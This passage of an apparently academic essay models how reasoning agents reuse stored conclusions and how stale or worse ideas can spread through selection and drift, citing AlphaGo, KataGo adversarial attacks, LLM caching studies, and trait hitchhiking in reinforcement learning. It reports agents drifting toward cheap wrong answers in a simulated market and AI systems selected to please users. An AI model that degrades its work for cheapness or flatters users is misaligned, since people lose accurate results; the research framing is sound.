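|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 6 | 0.03% | 169 | 2.9 |
| 63 | 0.3% | 32 | 16 |
| 630 | 3% | 160 | 157 |

At today's prices in this example, an agent that accepted no stale answers would pay about thirty times as much as one that accepted a few, so it is rational to accept some error. If computing were 100 times cheaper, the best interval would fall to about six uses and the share of stale answers to about 0.03%. That share is proportional to the square root of the cost of derivation, so cutting the cost a hundredfold cuts the share tenfold.

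If $C-c$ is less than $Lh$, the agent does best to derive the conclusion at every use, and the stale share falls to zero. In the example, this happens once computing is about 2,000 times cheaper. At the original price, it happens for any conclusion that would cost more than about ten million dollars each time it was used stale. This supports the view that a capable agent would recheck the conclusions that matter, at least if it knows which ones they are.

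More computing power reduces error only if the agent doesn't use it all on harder problems. If the agent takes on questions that need 100 times as much computation, deriving an answer costs 1,000 dollars again and the stale share returns to 0.3%. If it instead answered ten times as many questions of the same difficulty, its stale share would be a tenth of what it was, but it would act on a stale answer just as often.

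The same formula applies to the reservoir figure, which takes a week, or 168 hours, to compute. Suppose a change as important as the pipeline happens every twenty years on average, and each day with a stale figure does as much harm as losing ten hours of computing. The agent should then re-derive the figure about every 495 days, and after a change it would typically go on using the old figure for about eight months. In our example, the agent was still using the old figure eleven years later, which is longer than the computing time can justify.

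The model assumes that the agent knows how quickly its conclusions go stale. An agent that underestimated this rate by a factor of 100 would wait about 630 uses before deriving a conclusion again, and its total loss would be five times the minimum. The model also assumes that derivation always gives the right answer, and that a stale conclusion harms only the decisions that use it directly. Because the model doesn't include copying, it makes only the weakest kind of unavoidable error likely, which is a small number of stale answers at any one time.

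### Measured savings in language models

Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) measured how much computation language models save when answering a question if they have reasoned in advance. In *Sleep-time Compute*, they split mathematics problems into background information and a question. A model first received only the background and wrote notes on whatever it could infer. It then received the question together with the notes. On two sets of problems, models with notes reached the same accuracy using about a fifth as much computation after receiving the question.

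Writing the notes also takes computation, so Lin and colleagues counted the total cost when several questions shared the same background. They priced computation done while answering a question at ten times the rate for computation done beforehand, since fast answers are more expensive to provide. With ten questions per background, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5. The notes were less worthwhile when fewer questions shared a background, and they helped most with questions that were easy to predict from it.

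When the models had plenty of computation for the question itself, they did slightly better without the notes. The researchers suspected that irrelevant material in the notes distracted the models. They had varied the computation partly through the instructions. At the lower settings, they told the model not to recompute anything already in its notes. At the highest, they told it to recompute any number it took from them, so even careful use of the notes was slightly worse than starting again. The same pattern appeared when models had to predict which files a software change would affect. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now far from the best, so the exact amount of computation saved may differ for current ones.

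*Agentic Plan Caching* (2025) measured the effect of reusing compiled plans in language-model agents. These agents normally alternate between planning and acting, and planning is often the more expensive step. Across five sets of tasks, reusing plans reduced costs by 50.31% and waiting time by 27.28% on average, while the agents kept 96.61% of the best performance. Whether halving the cost is worth losing about 3% of performance depends on which tasks the agent fails. The saving might easily justify the loss for sorting email, but not for running a water supply.

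### Training and search in board games

Board games let us compare stored knowledge with fresh computation very precisely. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and an estimate $v$ of how likely the player is to win. A search then explores possible continuations, using the probabilities to choose which moves to try and the value estimates to judge the resulting positions.

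During training, the program ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. The search usually found a better move than the network had suggested. The training process then adjusted the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's recommendations $\pi_a$, and its value estimate closer to the result of the game $z$, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Apart from a term that discourages large parameters, it minimised

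$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a.$$

The network thus stores a compressed version of the results of millions of searches, and the next round of searches starts from there.

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero's finished network with and without search. They used Elo ratings, on which a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. The network alone, playing its most probable move, reached 3,055, only 89 points below the earlier program that had beaten the European champion Fan Hui. That program used 176 graphics processors and searched for five seconds per move. With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. If we take the scale literally, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. This difference comes from how much the network loses by answering every position with the same parameters. None of it comes from stale knowledge,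 because the rules of Go don't change.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search could be replaced by additional training. Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and each network played with different amounts of search, from one position to 512. On the 9×9 board, a player with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth of the search to reach the same strength, until the search was down to a single position.

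Jones had thought of search as needing much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones decided the key difference was that training must improve the network's play across all the positions that might arise, while search only has to deal with the one on the board. Since the two turned out to trade off at similar rates, whether more training is worthwhile depends heavily on the number of games. A player who will play once has little reason to spend more compute on training, but over a million games the training takes the same compute and the saving on search is a million times as large.

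The experiment also shows how quickly harder problems can use up extra computing power. Each one-step increase in board size multiplied the training needed for perfect play by seven. A hundredfold increase in computing power would therefore be enough to extend perfect play from a 7×7 board to a 9×9 board, with a little left over. An agent that always moved up to the largest board it could manage would never have computing power to spare for rechecking.

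### Errors that survive more search

A weakness in KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than people, is evidence that an agent can't always remove the errors in its stored knowledge by searching more. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program trained specifically to beat KataGo. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, which KataGo fails to predict. This worked even when KataGo's search visited ten million positions per move, over 6,000 times the number of simulations AlphaGo Zero used per move in training. One of the researchers learned the trick and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

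More search probably fails because it depends on the network that contains the error. If the value estimate wrongly rates the ring as safe, it will do so in most of the positions the search reaches, so the search will not detect the threat. The move probabilities may also direct the search away from the moves that would save the ring. The water agent could have a similar problem when it re-derives its reservoir figure. If the new calculation uses a stored estimate of how much water the city draws from the northern reservoir, and that estimate predates the pipeline, the agent could compute for another week and get the same answer.

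KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness by adding positions from such attacks to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new versions of the attack still succeeded. One won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, and another won 56% against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. The original attack had won more often against a version without the extra training, so the correction had some effect.

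This is good evidence that a very capable system can have a serious error in its stored knowledge that persists despite a great deal of search and some targeted training. It is weaker evidence about how much such errors matter in ordinary use. An opponent had to look for this error deliberately, and KataGo remained superhuman against opponents who didn't know about it. People also find the positions easy to handle, which suggests that an agent could detect many such errors by consulting a second system that doesn't share its network.

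### How people reuse their answers

People also reuse earlier inferences, and psychologists have shown that errors can pass from one answer to the next. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, asked 146 people about a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. The general had a 50% chance of defecting. Every other officer had a 70% chance if his superior defected and a 30% chance if his superior stayed loyal. One question was whether an officer had defected, given what his two subordinates had done. A harder question was about the general, and people could answer it by building on their answer to the easier one.

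Half the participants saw the easier question first. Gershman and Goodman inserted each person's answer to it into the correct formula for the harder question, and compared the result with the person's actual answer. The correlation was 0.28 when the easier question came first and −0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when it came later. A correlation of 0.28 is weak, accounting for about 8% of the variation in people's answers. But in a second experiment, people were also faster at the harder question, relative to a similar one, if they had already answered the easier one.

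In *Amortized Hypothesis Generation* (2017), Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues tested whether a biased answer would distort a later one. They asked 84 people to imagine that a friend was looking at a photo and had mentioned, for example, a table. Participants then estimated the chance that the photo also contained something beginning with C. Some versions of the question included unlikely examples, such as a cannon, a cow or a canoe, which tend to lower people's estimates. Everyone then estimated the chance of an object beginning with C or R, this time without examples.

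*Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality* reports that people's first estimates averaged 31.4% with the unlikely examples and 49.7% without any. Both groups then answered the same second question, and their estimates averaged 46.4% and 56.8%, respectively. More than half of the original distortion had therefore carried over into a new conclusion. Likely examples, such as a chair or a computer, raised the first estimate but had a much weaker effect on the second.

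People might simply have been staying close to the last number they gave. To test this, Dasgupta and colleagues asked another 80 people some second questions that didn't overlap with the first, such as one about T or R after one about C. The distortion no longer carried over to a statistically significant degree. *Remembrance of Inferences Past* added a third experiment and concluded that people reuse earlier inferences only when the questions are related. This selectiveness limits how far an error can spread, but errors still spread to questions where they look relevant. The experiments followed each error for only one further answer, so they don't show whether it would fade or persist through a longer chain.

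The 80 participants also had to remember three digits while they answered one of the two questions. When they did this during the second question, they remembered the digits better if that question overlapped with the first, presumably because reusing the earlier answer left more attention for the digits. Remembering digits during the first question made the distortion in the second larger. Dasgupta and colleagues took this as a sign that people had kept a summary, such as "about 30%", and not the objects they had thought of to reach it. Someone who remembers only the 30% can't tell that it came from thinking about cannons and canoes.

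## How reuse can select for ideas that are not true or useful

Errors can pass from one answer to the next, as in the photo experiments, but they become a larger share of a person's beliefs only if they multiply faster than the person's other conclusions. Biologists call this selection, and they know fairly precisely what it requires.

### What selection requires

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) discuss the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. The members of a population must vary, their differences must affect how many descendants they leave, and the descendants must resemble their parents. These conditions are not specific to genes or living things. An agent's notes meet them if the notes differ, using a note leads to more notes like it, and this happens faster for some notes than for others.

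Any large store contains different notes, and any search method finds some of them more readily than others. The doubtful condition is copying, because looking up a note doesn't copy it. Reuse leads to copying only if the agent does something more, such as writing new notes based on old ones or training a network on its own past answers. The water agent did the first when it derived several hundred notes from its reservoir figure. A weaker version of the same effect occurs if the agent ranks notes by how often it has used them, or deletes those it hasn't used lately.

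Boudry and Friederich follow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in treating selection as a matter of degree. Computer viruses are a borderline case because they multiply at different rates but mostly never mutate. Empires are another because successful ones grow without producing smaller ones. An agent's memory could also be a borderline case. If the agent deletes unused notes but never writes new ones based on old ones, selection can remove some of its ideas but can't build new ones.

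### Whether one mind contains a population

In a comment on Kokotajlo's post about memes in highly capable minds, Daniel Filan pointed out that meme theory needs a population in which memes spread. A single very clever AI would presumably not exchange memes with computers about as clever as a spreadsheet. Filan thought that many similar AIs could form a population, and that their memes might be hard to predict if the AIs thought differently from people. Kokotajlo replied with a scenario in which a few early AIs host ordinary human memes and seem well behaved, but different memes flourish once there are many AIs, because AIs are a different environment for memes than people are.

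This leaves open what would happen in a single superintelligence. It would probably run as many copies at once, and the copies could pass ideas to one another. But relying on copies means accepting Filan's point, and memetic drift would then depend on how much the copies communicate, which a designer can restrict. A single copy might also have parts that exchange results, such as a forecaster, a planner and a program that schedules repairs. If the forecaster writes "assume full reservoirs" and the other two adopt it, the phrase has spread, though three parts are a very small population.

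A single agent's notes can themselves be the population that evolves. Lewontin's conditions for natural selection don't require each member to belong to a different agent; bacteria can evolve in a single flask. An agent with 100,000 notes has a large enough population, provided that its notes give rise to further notes.

Psychologists use this idea to model human memory. *Evolution in Mind* (Suchow, Bourgin and Griffiths, 2017) describes a mind as holding "populations" of thoughts and memories. In one model, a person tries to remember several objects for a few seconds. The mind has a fixed number of units, each supporting the memory of one object. At every step, one unit switches to supporting the same object as another unit. An object with too few units becomes inaccessible. A version with 48 units reproduced how many objects people remember as time passes, starting with anywhere from one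 to twelve, and the tendency of their memory to level off at one object.

Engineers deliberately build such populations in particle filters, programs that estimate an unknown quantity, such as a ship's position, by keeping a large set of guesses. After each observation, the program copies the guesses under which that observation was likely and drops many of the others. Suchow and colleagues point out that this procedure is formally the same as a standard model of selection in biology.

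So a single mind can contain the kind of population that selection requires. This doesn't show that long-lived beliefs multiply inside a mind at different rates, because the memory model covers only a few seconds. In a particle filter, guesses multiply because they fit the evidence, which is what an agent would want.

### A worse conclusion that is easier to retrieve

Suppose an agent has two conclusions about the same kind of question. Conclusion A gives the right answer 90% of the time and conclusion B gives it 60% of the time. B is shorter and matches more searches, so the agent retrieves a note of B 1.1 times as readily as a note of A. After each use it records what it did, and these records are the notes it searches in the next round. If B accounts for a share $p$ of uses in one round, its share in the next is

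$$p' = \frac{1.1\,p}{1.1\,p + (1-p)}.$$

The ratio of B to A grows by 10% each round. If B starts at 1% of uses, a ratio of 1 to 99, it reaches half of uses after about 48 rounds and 99% after another 48. By then, the agent's accuracy has fallen from nearly 90% to just over 60%, although neither conclusion has changed. An advantage of only 1% would have the same effect, but B would take about 460 rounds to reach half of uses.

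If the agent looked up its notes without recording each use, B would make up about 1.1% of uses in every round, and the agent would hardly be worse off. The harm comes from copying, which makes this small bias grow instead of staying constant.

In the model, the agent never learns whether its answers were right. This is unrealistic for most of what an agent does, and adding such feedback changes the result a great deal. Before adding it, it helps to have a general way to measure how selection affects accuracy.

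### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average of any trait changes in a population. The trait here is accuracy. Let $p_i$ be the share of uses that go to conclusion $i$, let $z_i$ be its accuracy, and let $w_i$ be the factor by which its share grows in one round. Copying may also alter a conclusion, changing its accuracy by $\Delta z_i$. The new average accuracy is then

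$$\sum_i p_i w_i (z_i + \Delta z_i).$$

Subtracting the old average, $\sum_i p_i z_i$, gives the change. The shares always add up to one, so the average of $w_i$ is also one, and the result simplifies to

$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \sum_i p_i w_i\, \Delta z_i.$$

The first term, the covariance between growth and accuracy, is positive if more accurate conclusions tend to grow faster and negative if they tend to grow more slowly. The second term covers changes during copying and is zero if the agent copies its notes exactly.

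When A and B have equal shares, average accuracy is 0.750. One round multiplies A's share by 0.952 and B's by 1.048. The covariance is about −0.007, so average accuracy falls to 0.743. When B accounts for only 1% of uses, one round lowers the average by about 0.0003. An agent that monitored only its average accuracy would therefore have trouble noticing B until it was common.

The equation holds for any population, so we can't learn from it whether growth and accuracy will go together in a given mind. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derived the same equation for language models in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* and warned that it accounts for changes but doesn't forecast them. Their population is all the responses one model might give. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that earn a reward, which also makes any trait those responses happen to share more common.

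Soubki and colleagues first tested this in a simulation with 512 questions and 16 possible answers to each. Some answers had a trait that did not affect the reward but was more common among the better answers. The trait spread during training. When they made it more common among the worse answers, it declined. They call this hitchhiking and compare it to an experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959. Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

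The researchers then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint, and the model earned a reward only for the right answer. If the hints were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. If they were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong hints had almost no effect on it by the end. The questions had four options, so a hint that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a guess. The model had therefore learned to follow hints when doing so helped it earn rewards, and this failed when the hints became unreliable. This is closer to a conclusion becoming outdated than to a useless idea spreading because it is easy to reuse.

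### When selection does the same work as inference

Selection can also improve an agent's beliefs. Suppose the water agent has 100 notes about why a reservoir is falling, of which 20 give a leak as the cause and 80 give dry weather. The agent then finds damp ground below the dam. The chance of damp ground is 90% if there is a leak and 30% if there isn't. If each kind of note multiplies in proportion to these chances, the ratio of leak notes to dry-weather notes becomes 18 to 24, so 43% of the notes now give a leak as the cause.

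Bayes's rule, which specifies how evidence should change a belief, gives exactly the same answer. If $P(H_i)$ is the probability of a hypothesis before some evidence $E$, its probability afterwards is

$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(H_i)\,P(E \mid H_i)}{P(E)}.$$

The replicator equation, a standard model of selection, gives the share of each type in the next generation. If $f_i$ is the growth of type $i$ and $\bar f$ is the average growth, the new share is

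$$p_i' = \frac{p_i\, f_i}{\bar f}.$$

Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, matched the replicator equation to Bayesian updating term by term. A type's share of the population corresponds to the probability of a hypothesis, and its growth corresponds to the likelihood, which is how probable the hypothesis makes the evidence. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, independently found the same match and described Bayesian updating as natural selection without variation in a fluctuating environment.

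Shalizi also proved that, under certain technical conditions, Bayesian updating moves towards the least wrong of the available hypotheses, even if all of them are wrong, but it can't add a better one. Updating also reduces the variety of hypotheses, which can make predictions less accurate. If one forecast is ten units too high and another is ten too low, their average is exactly right, so an agent that kept only one of them would do worse than an agent that averaged both.

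The match means we can't object to reuse in itself. If ideas multiply in an agent's memory exactly as fast as the evidence supports them, the agent is reasoning well, and calling the ideas memes adds nothing. Reuse misleads the agent only when an idea multiplies faster or slower than its success at predicting warrants.

Reuse can depart from Bayes's rule when an idea grows faster because it is already common. Harper notes that the replicator equation allows this, whereas in Bayes's rule the likelihood of the evidence doesn't depend on how many people believe the hypothesis. Suppose two notes are equally accurate, one has 60% of uses, and each note's uses are multiplied every round by a factor proportional to its current share. The more common note reaches 69% after one round and 84% after two, although the agent has learned nothing.

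An idea can also grow faster than others regardless of what the agent observes. In *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026) studied an agent that plans against an opponent and gives more weight to strategies with higher expected payoffs. They proved that this reweighting can't be a form of Bayesian updating if one strategy has a higher payoff than another whatever the opponent does. In Bayesian updating, each strategy would have to be treated as a prediction that assigns probabilities to the opponent's possible actions. Each prediction's probabilities must add up to 100%, so one prediction can't give every action a higher probability than another prediction does.

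B's advantage in retrieval has the same form, since B gains 10% on A each round whatever happens. After 48 rounds with no evidence favouring B, the agent relies on B as much as if it had seen evidence favouring B by about 97 to 1.

But growth that departs from the evidence isn't always harmful. A strategy that does better than the alternatives whatever the opponent does is the right one to adopt. A note that the pumps fail below 20% may be useful even if they fail only below 15%, because it leaves a safety margin. The value of a sub-goal depends on how much it helps with the agent's terminal goals. Growth is worrying when it depends on neither the idea's truth nor its usefulness.

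### How much feedback stops B

Suppose the agent finds out whether its answer was right in a fraction $f$ of uses, and deletes the record whenever the answer was wrong. A fails 10% of the time, so a fraction $1 - 0.1f$ of its records survive. B fails 40% of the time but has its advantage in retrieval, so its growth is proportional to $1.1(1 - 0.4f)$. B gains on A only if

$$1.1(1 - 0.4f) > 1 - 0.1f,$$

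which means that $f$ must be less than about 0.29.

| Share of uses with feedback | Change in the ratio of B to A each round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +10% | B rises from 1% to half of uses in about 48 rounds |
| 10% | +6.7% | the same rise takes about 71 rounds |
| 20% | +3.3% | the same rise takes about 143 rounds |
| 50% | −7.4% | B falls from half of uses to 1% in about 60 rounds |
| 100% | −27% | the same fall takes about 15 rounds |

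The agent therefore needs feedback on less than a third of its uses to stop B, even though B starts with an advantage in every search. This supports the view that a capable agent would keep bad ideas from spreading.

The result depends on how much worse B is. If B were right 85% of the time, it would displace A even with feedback on every use, because 1.1 × 0.85 is more than 0.90. The same 10% advantage in retrieval would let any conclusion that is right more than about 82% of the time displace A. The agent might lose up to eight percentage points of accuracy in this way, but not thirty. Small errors are therefore much harder to remove than large ones. Even at its original accuracy, B would displace A despite complete feedback if the agent retrieved it more than 1.5 times as readily.

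The calculation assumes that the agent is equally likely to notice either conclusion's failures. If it instead notices half of A's failures and a tenth of B's, B gains about 11% on A each round, slightly more than it would with no feedback. This could easily happen with sub-goals. The water agent learns within hours if a pump setting is wrong, because somebody's taps run dry. An unnecessary reservoir only uses up money that would have done more good elsewhere, and to notice that, the agent would have to work out what else the money could have bought.

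### Selection for cheap answers

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran an experiment that resembles the two ends of this table. They asked twenty agents to multiply and subtract five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. All the agents used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in a short written instruction. Each agent earned 100 units of currency for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one whose instruction was rewritten from a profitable agent's.

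In one market, the agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer, and their accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other market, there was no fine, but the agents paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Their accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, and their answers became about half as long. By the end, instructions in this market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, all the surviving instructions descended from the same one of the original twenty.

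Instructions that took less effort to use were passed on more often, though no agent was trying to get away with bad work. The agents had no memory and received no feedback, and neither they nor the model that rewrote the instructions knew the market's rules. The experiment is good evidence that selection for ease of use can ruin accuracy when errors have no consequences, but does not when the consequences are serious.

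The experiment is weaker evidence about a single mind. The researchers supplied the population, the copying and the bankruptcies, and a lone agent might lack any of them. They also chose a task in which short answers are usually worse, because this model does arithmetic more accurately when it writes out the steps. Answer length and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82 across the agents. Short notes in an agent's memory, by contrast, may be as accurate as long ones.

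### Ideas that agents rebuild instead of copying

The anthropologist Dan Sperber has objected that people rarely copy ideas. They hear something, infer what the speaker meant, and build their own version of it. Someone who retells a joke doesn't repeat it word for word, and may repair the punchline if the last person spoiled it. So an idea may be common because many people rebuild it in the same way, rather than because it was copied more often than its rivals.

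The objection applies to machines that summarise their notes. The agent rewrote "Keep the northern reservoir at least four-fifths full" as "stored water is always worth having" instead of copying it exactly, and the result depended on how the agent summarises.

One reply is that it depends on what we count as the same idea. Boudry and Friederich describe a meme as something that persists at the right level of abstraction. "Stored water is always worth having" and "never let a reservoir run low" are worded differently, but the agent may do the same thing after reading either.

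The second term of the Price equation accounts for rebuilding. Suppose the agent sometimes notices a problem while rewriting B and turns it into A. If it does this for 5% of B's copies, then when A and B are used equally often, the corrections raise accuracy slightly more than B's easier retrieval lowers it. B would still spread from a low level, but it would settle at about 45% of uses. If the agent corrected one copy in eleven, B would die out. Sperber's point could therefore be good news, since even occasional sensible rewriting can undo selection.

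Rewriting can also make ideas worse. Suppose that each time the agent shortens its copies of A, it drops an important exception from 5% of them, which turns those copies into B. Even if the agent retrieved both conclusions equally readily, so that there was no selection, B would account for half of uses after about 14 rounds, more than three times as fast as in the original example.

To measure the effect of rewriting separately, Pilgrim and colleagues did a third set of runs in which they replaced two randomly chosen agents each round with rewritten versions of others, also chosen at random. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, though with only ten runs this could have been chance. If rewriting had any bias, it was towards longer and more accurate answers. Accuracy still fell to 10% in the market that charged for tokens, so selection can evidently overcome rewriting that pushes the other way,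 at least when the selection is strong.

### The agent as a breeder

Boudry and Friederich raise a different difficulty for the comparison with evolution. They were answering Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who had argued in 2023 that natural selection would make AI systems selfish and eager for power. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs do too, and people have bred most dogs to be gentle. They argue that selection tends to produce selfish creatures when no one directs it, so the traits that evolve depend on who controls reproduction.

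Boudry and Friederich apply the same reasoning to ideas. People once picked up songs, rituals and superstitions without much thought, so it was helpful to ask what made a superstition catching. Now people often design their laws and languages, so asking what makes an idea catching explains less. They expect this shift towards design to go further with greater intelligence, and they doubt that a superintelligence would leave its own development to blind selection.

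An agent that decides which notes to keep is a breeder in this sense. It could also stop B from spreading without finding out that B is worse. Once it knew that short notes come up 1.1 times as often, it could divide their scores by 1.1. Or it could stop adding another copy of a note each time it uses one, which would leave B at about 1% of uses. Limited computing power doesn't prevent either remedy. This is the best reason to doubt that reuse-based selection is unavoidable, because a bounded agent must reuse its conclusions but needn't let reuse determine which of them multiply.

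But breeders also get results they didn't want. Belyaev's foxes developed floppy ears, which he wasn't breeding for. Boudry and Friederich mention that potato varieties have often turned poisonous during breeding, and they warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025), a shorter essay on the same argument, adds that dogs still sometimes bite after thousands of years of breeding. Darwin wrote that breeders can select only for what they can see. Similarly, an agent can't select for accuracy where it never learns whether it was right.

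Those who deliberately choose which ideas to keep may also choose them for reasons other than truth. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI systems are under selection to please their users, which makes them submissive instead of domineering. On this view, the danger is that they confirm people's unrealistic beliefs. Similarly, an agent that kept whichever notes made its plans easiest to approve would be selecting ideas for approval, whether or not they were true.

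An agent also doesn't necessarily control all of its notes' reproduction. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry distinguishes breeding from "ferality", in which animals or AI systems reproduce without anyone's supervision. House cats are somewhere in between, because people feed them but most cats choose their own mates. Many of an agent's notes may also be in between. The agent might consider carefully whether to keep its annual plan, while its search program determines thousands of times a day which notes the next plan will build on. The agent could judge many more notes than it could re-derive, but it would have to know that its search program was, in effect, selecting among them.

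The standards for selecting ideas can change too. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) considers AI systems that design their own successors, where the traits of later systems depend partly on how successfully earlier ones designed and spread their descendants. Something similar could happen inside one agent if it stores its rules for judging notes alongside the notes. A rule such as "keep whatever comes up often" would help to fill the store with notes that come up often, and the rule might well come up often enough to be kept for the same reason.

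## Random copying as a source of change

An idea can take over a store of notes even if nothing favours it. Suppose the water agent keeps 100 notes about its pumps. Half state, correctly, that the pumps fail when a reservoir falls below 15%, and the other half give the figure as 20%. Every night the agent replaces the file with 100 new notes, each copied from a note picked at random from the day before. Each note is equally likely to be picked, so on average each kind keeps half the places. But the first night may produce 54 notes of one kind and 46 of the other, and the next night's copies are then drawn from that uneven mix. Later copying has no tendency to restore the even split, and a kind with no copies left can't return. After about 140 nights on average, all 100 notes will give the same figure, which is as likely to be wrong as right.

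This is neutral drift, and it can replace a better idea with a worse one. Conclusion B spread because it was 10% easier to retrieve, but it could have displaced the more accurate A without that advantage. Starting from 1% of uses, it would have had only about a 1% chance of doing so.

### How quickly chance removes an idea

*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) gives a mathematical model of text that programs both learn from and add to. In the simplest version, the text has $M$ words, and in each generation a program replaces some of them with words drawn in proportion to their current frequency. A word that starts with $k$ copies eventually fills the whole text with probability $k/M$, and otherwise dies out. This is because the expected number of copies stays at $k$, and the final number is either $M$ or zero, so the probability of $M$ must be $k/M$. Replacing a smaller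 part of the text each generation delays the outcome but doesn't change these probabilities.

A larger store greatly slows the loss of common ideas but barely protects rare ones. If the water agent had 100,000 notes instead of 100, evenly split between two versions, it would take about 380 years of nightly rewriting for one version to replace the other, far longer than the agent's fifty years in charge. But a note with a single copy has a 37% chance of disappearing on the first night, however large the store is, and an 84% chance of disappearing within ten nights. The agent's only record that the pipeline has opened could be such a note. The several hundred notes derived from the old reservoir figure would be much safer.

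Riis ran a similar loop on the fiction of Arthur Conan Doyle. A program learned to predict each word from the two before it, wrote a new text, learned from that, and continued for 12 generations. When each new text replaced the old one entirely, 47% of Doyle's distinct words survived, but only 21% of the distinct three-word sequences. When the program replaced a quarter of the text each time, 86% of the words and 72% of the sequences survived. Works by Jane Austen and Charles Darwin gave similar results. The process can also remove mistakes, since rare misspellings that Riis added to Austen's text became less common, but so did Austen's own rare words.

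Riis proved that if programs add whatever they generate to a body of text, the text eventually contains only patterns that a program with a short memory could produce. Some rules that select for quality or correctness, rather than leaving the text to chance, preserve longer patterns. These programs are far simpler than current language models, and Riis offers them as a case that mathematicians can solve exactly.

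Drift also requires the agent to rebuild its store by sampling from it. If the water agent leaves its notes in place, it loses none of them by chance.

### Why samples lead to consensus

Drift can occur even if no one copies a whole belief. In Tanaka's model, each of $N$ agents holds a probability for each of $K$ labels, such as possible names for an object. At each step, chance picks one agent to speak and another to listen. The speaker draws $m$ labels at random according to its own probabilities. The listener then moves its probabilities $x$ a fraction $a$ of the way towards the proportions $y$ in that message:

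$$x' = (1-a)\,x + a\,y.$$

Suppose there are eight agents and two labels, every agent assigns each label a probability of 50%, and $a$ is 0.5. The first speaker sends "red". The listener's probability for "red" rises to 75%, which raises the group's average from 50% to about 53%. The message contained no information, because the speaker was equally likely to send "blue". But the listener treats it as evidence, and the next speaker is slightly more likely to say "red".

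Steps towards "red" and "blue" cancel out on average, so neither label gains in the long run. Agreement does grow, because a step in either direction takes the group away from an even split. Tanaka measures agreement by squaring the group's average probability for each label and adding the squares. The result is $1/K$ if the group is evenly split and 1 if everyone is certain of the same label. Starting from an even split, each interaction raises it on average by

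$$\frac{a^2}{mN^2}\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right).$$

One listener's change moves the group's average by an amount proportional to $a/N$, so the square of that movement is proportional to $a^2/N^2$. A message with $m$ labels reflects the speaker's beliefs more accurately than a single label, which divides the effect by $m$. In the example, agreement rises by about 0.002, from 0.5 to 0.502, as predicted.

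The process slows near consensus, since a speaker who is nearly certain of "red" nearly always says "red". With three labels and $a$ at 0.5, Tanaka's approximation implies that eight agents need about 490 interactions to reach an agreement of 0.9, and that 24 agents need about 4,400. The approximation works best when $a$ is small. Tanaka's proof that the group always reaches full consensus covers only $a = 1$, when the listener adopts the message outright. For smaller values, the proofs concern averages, though in simulations each run tends to settle on one label.

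If the speaker instead sends its exact probabilities, a group that starts undecided stays undecided, so the drift comes entirely from reducing a belief to a few samples.

### When a slight bias decides the winner

Tanaka then adds a small bias $h$, which multiplies a speaker's odds of saying one of two labels by $e^h$. If $h$ is 0.01, an undecided speaker says the favoured label 50.25% of the time. From an even start, the chance that this label wins is approximately

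$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-mNh/a}}.$$

The exponent compares the effect of the bias with that of random sampling. In the time it takes each agent to listen once on average, the bias moves the group by an amount proportional to $ah$, and sampling adds random variation proportional to $a^2/(mN)$. Dividing the first by the second gives $mNh/a$. The table uses $a = 0.5$, $m = 1$ and $h = 0.01$.

| Agents | Chance that the favoured label wins |
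|---|---|
| 8 | 54% |
| 50 | 73% |
| 200 | 98% |
| 800 | more than 99.9999% |

In a large group, chance therefore matters less and even a slight bias decides the outcome. Longer messages have the same effect. Listeners who change their minds more readily have the opposite effect, because each random sample influences them more.

A superintelligence might run thousands of copies of itself and let them exchange long messages. Its conclusions would depend less on luck than those of a small group, but they wouldn't necessarily be more accurate, since the formula applies equally to a bias towards a false idea. The bias might also be harder to notice. If chance decided an answer, an agent can find out by repeating the process and seeing whether the answer changes, but a slight bias in a large group gives the same answer every time, which looks just like agreement on the truth.

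### Tests with language models

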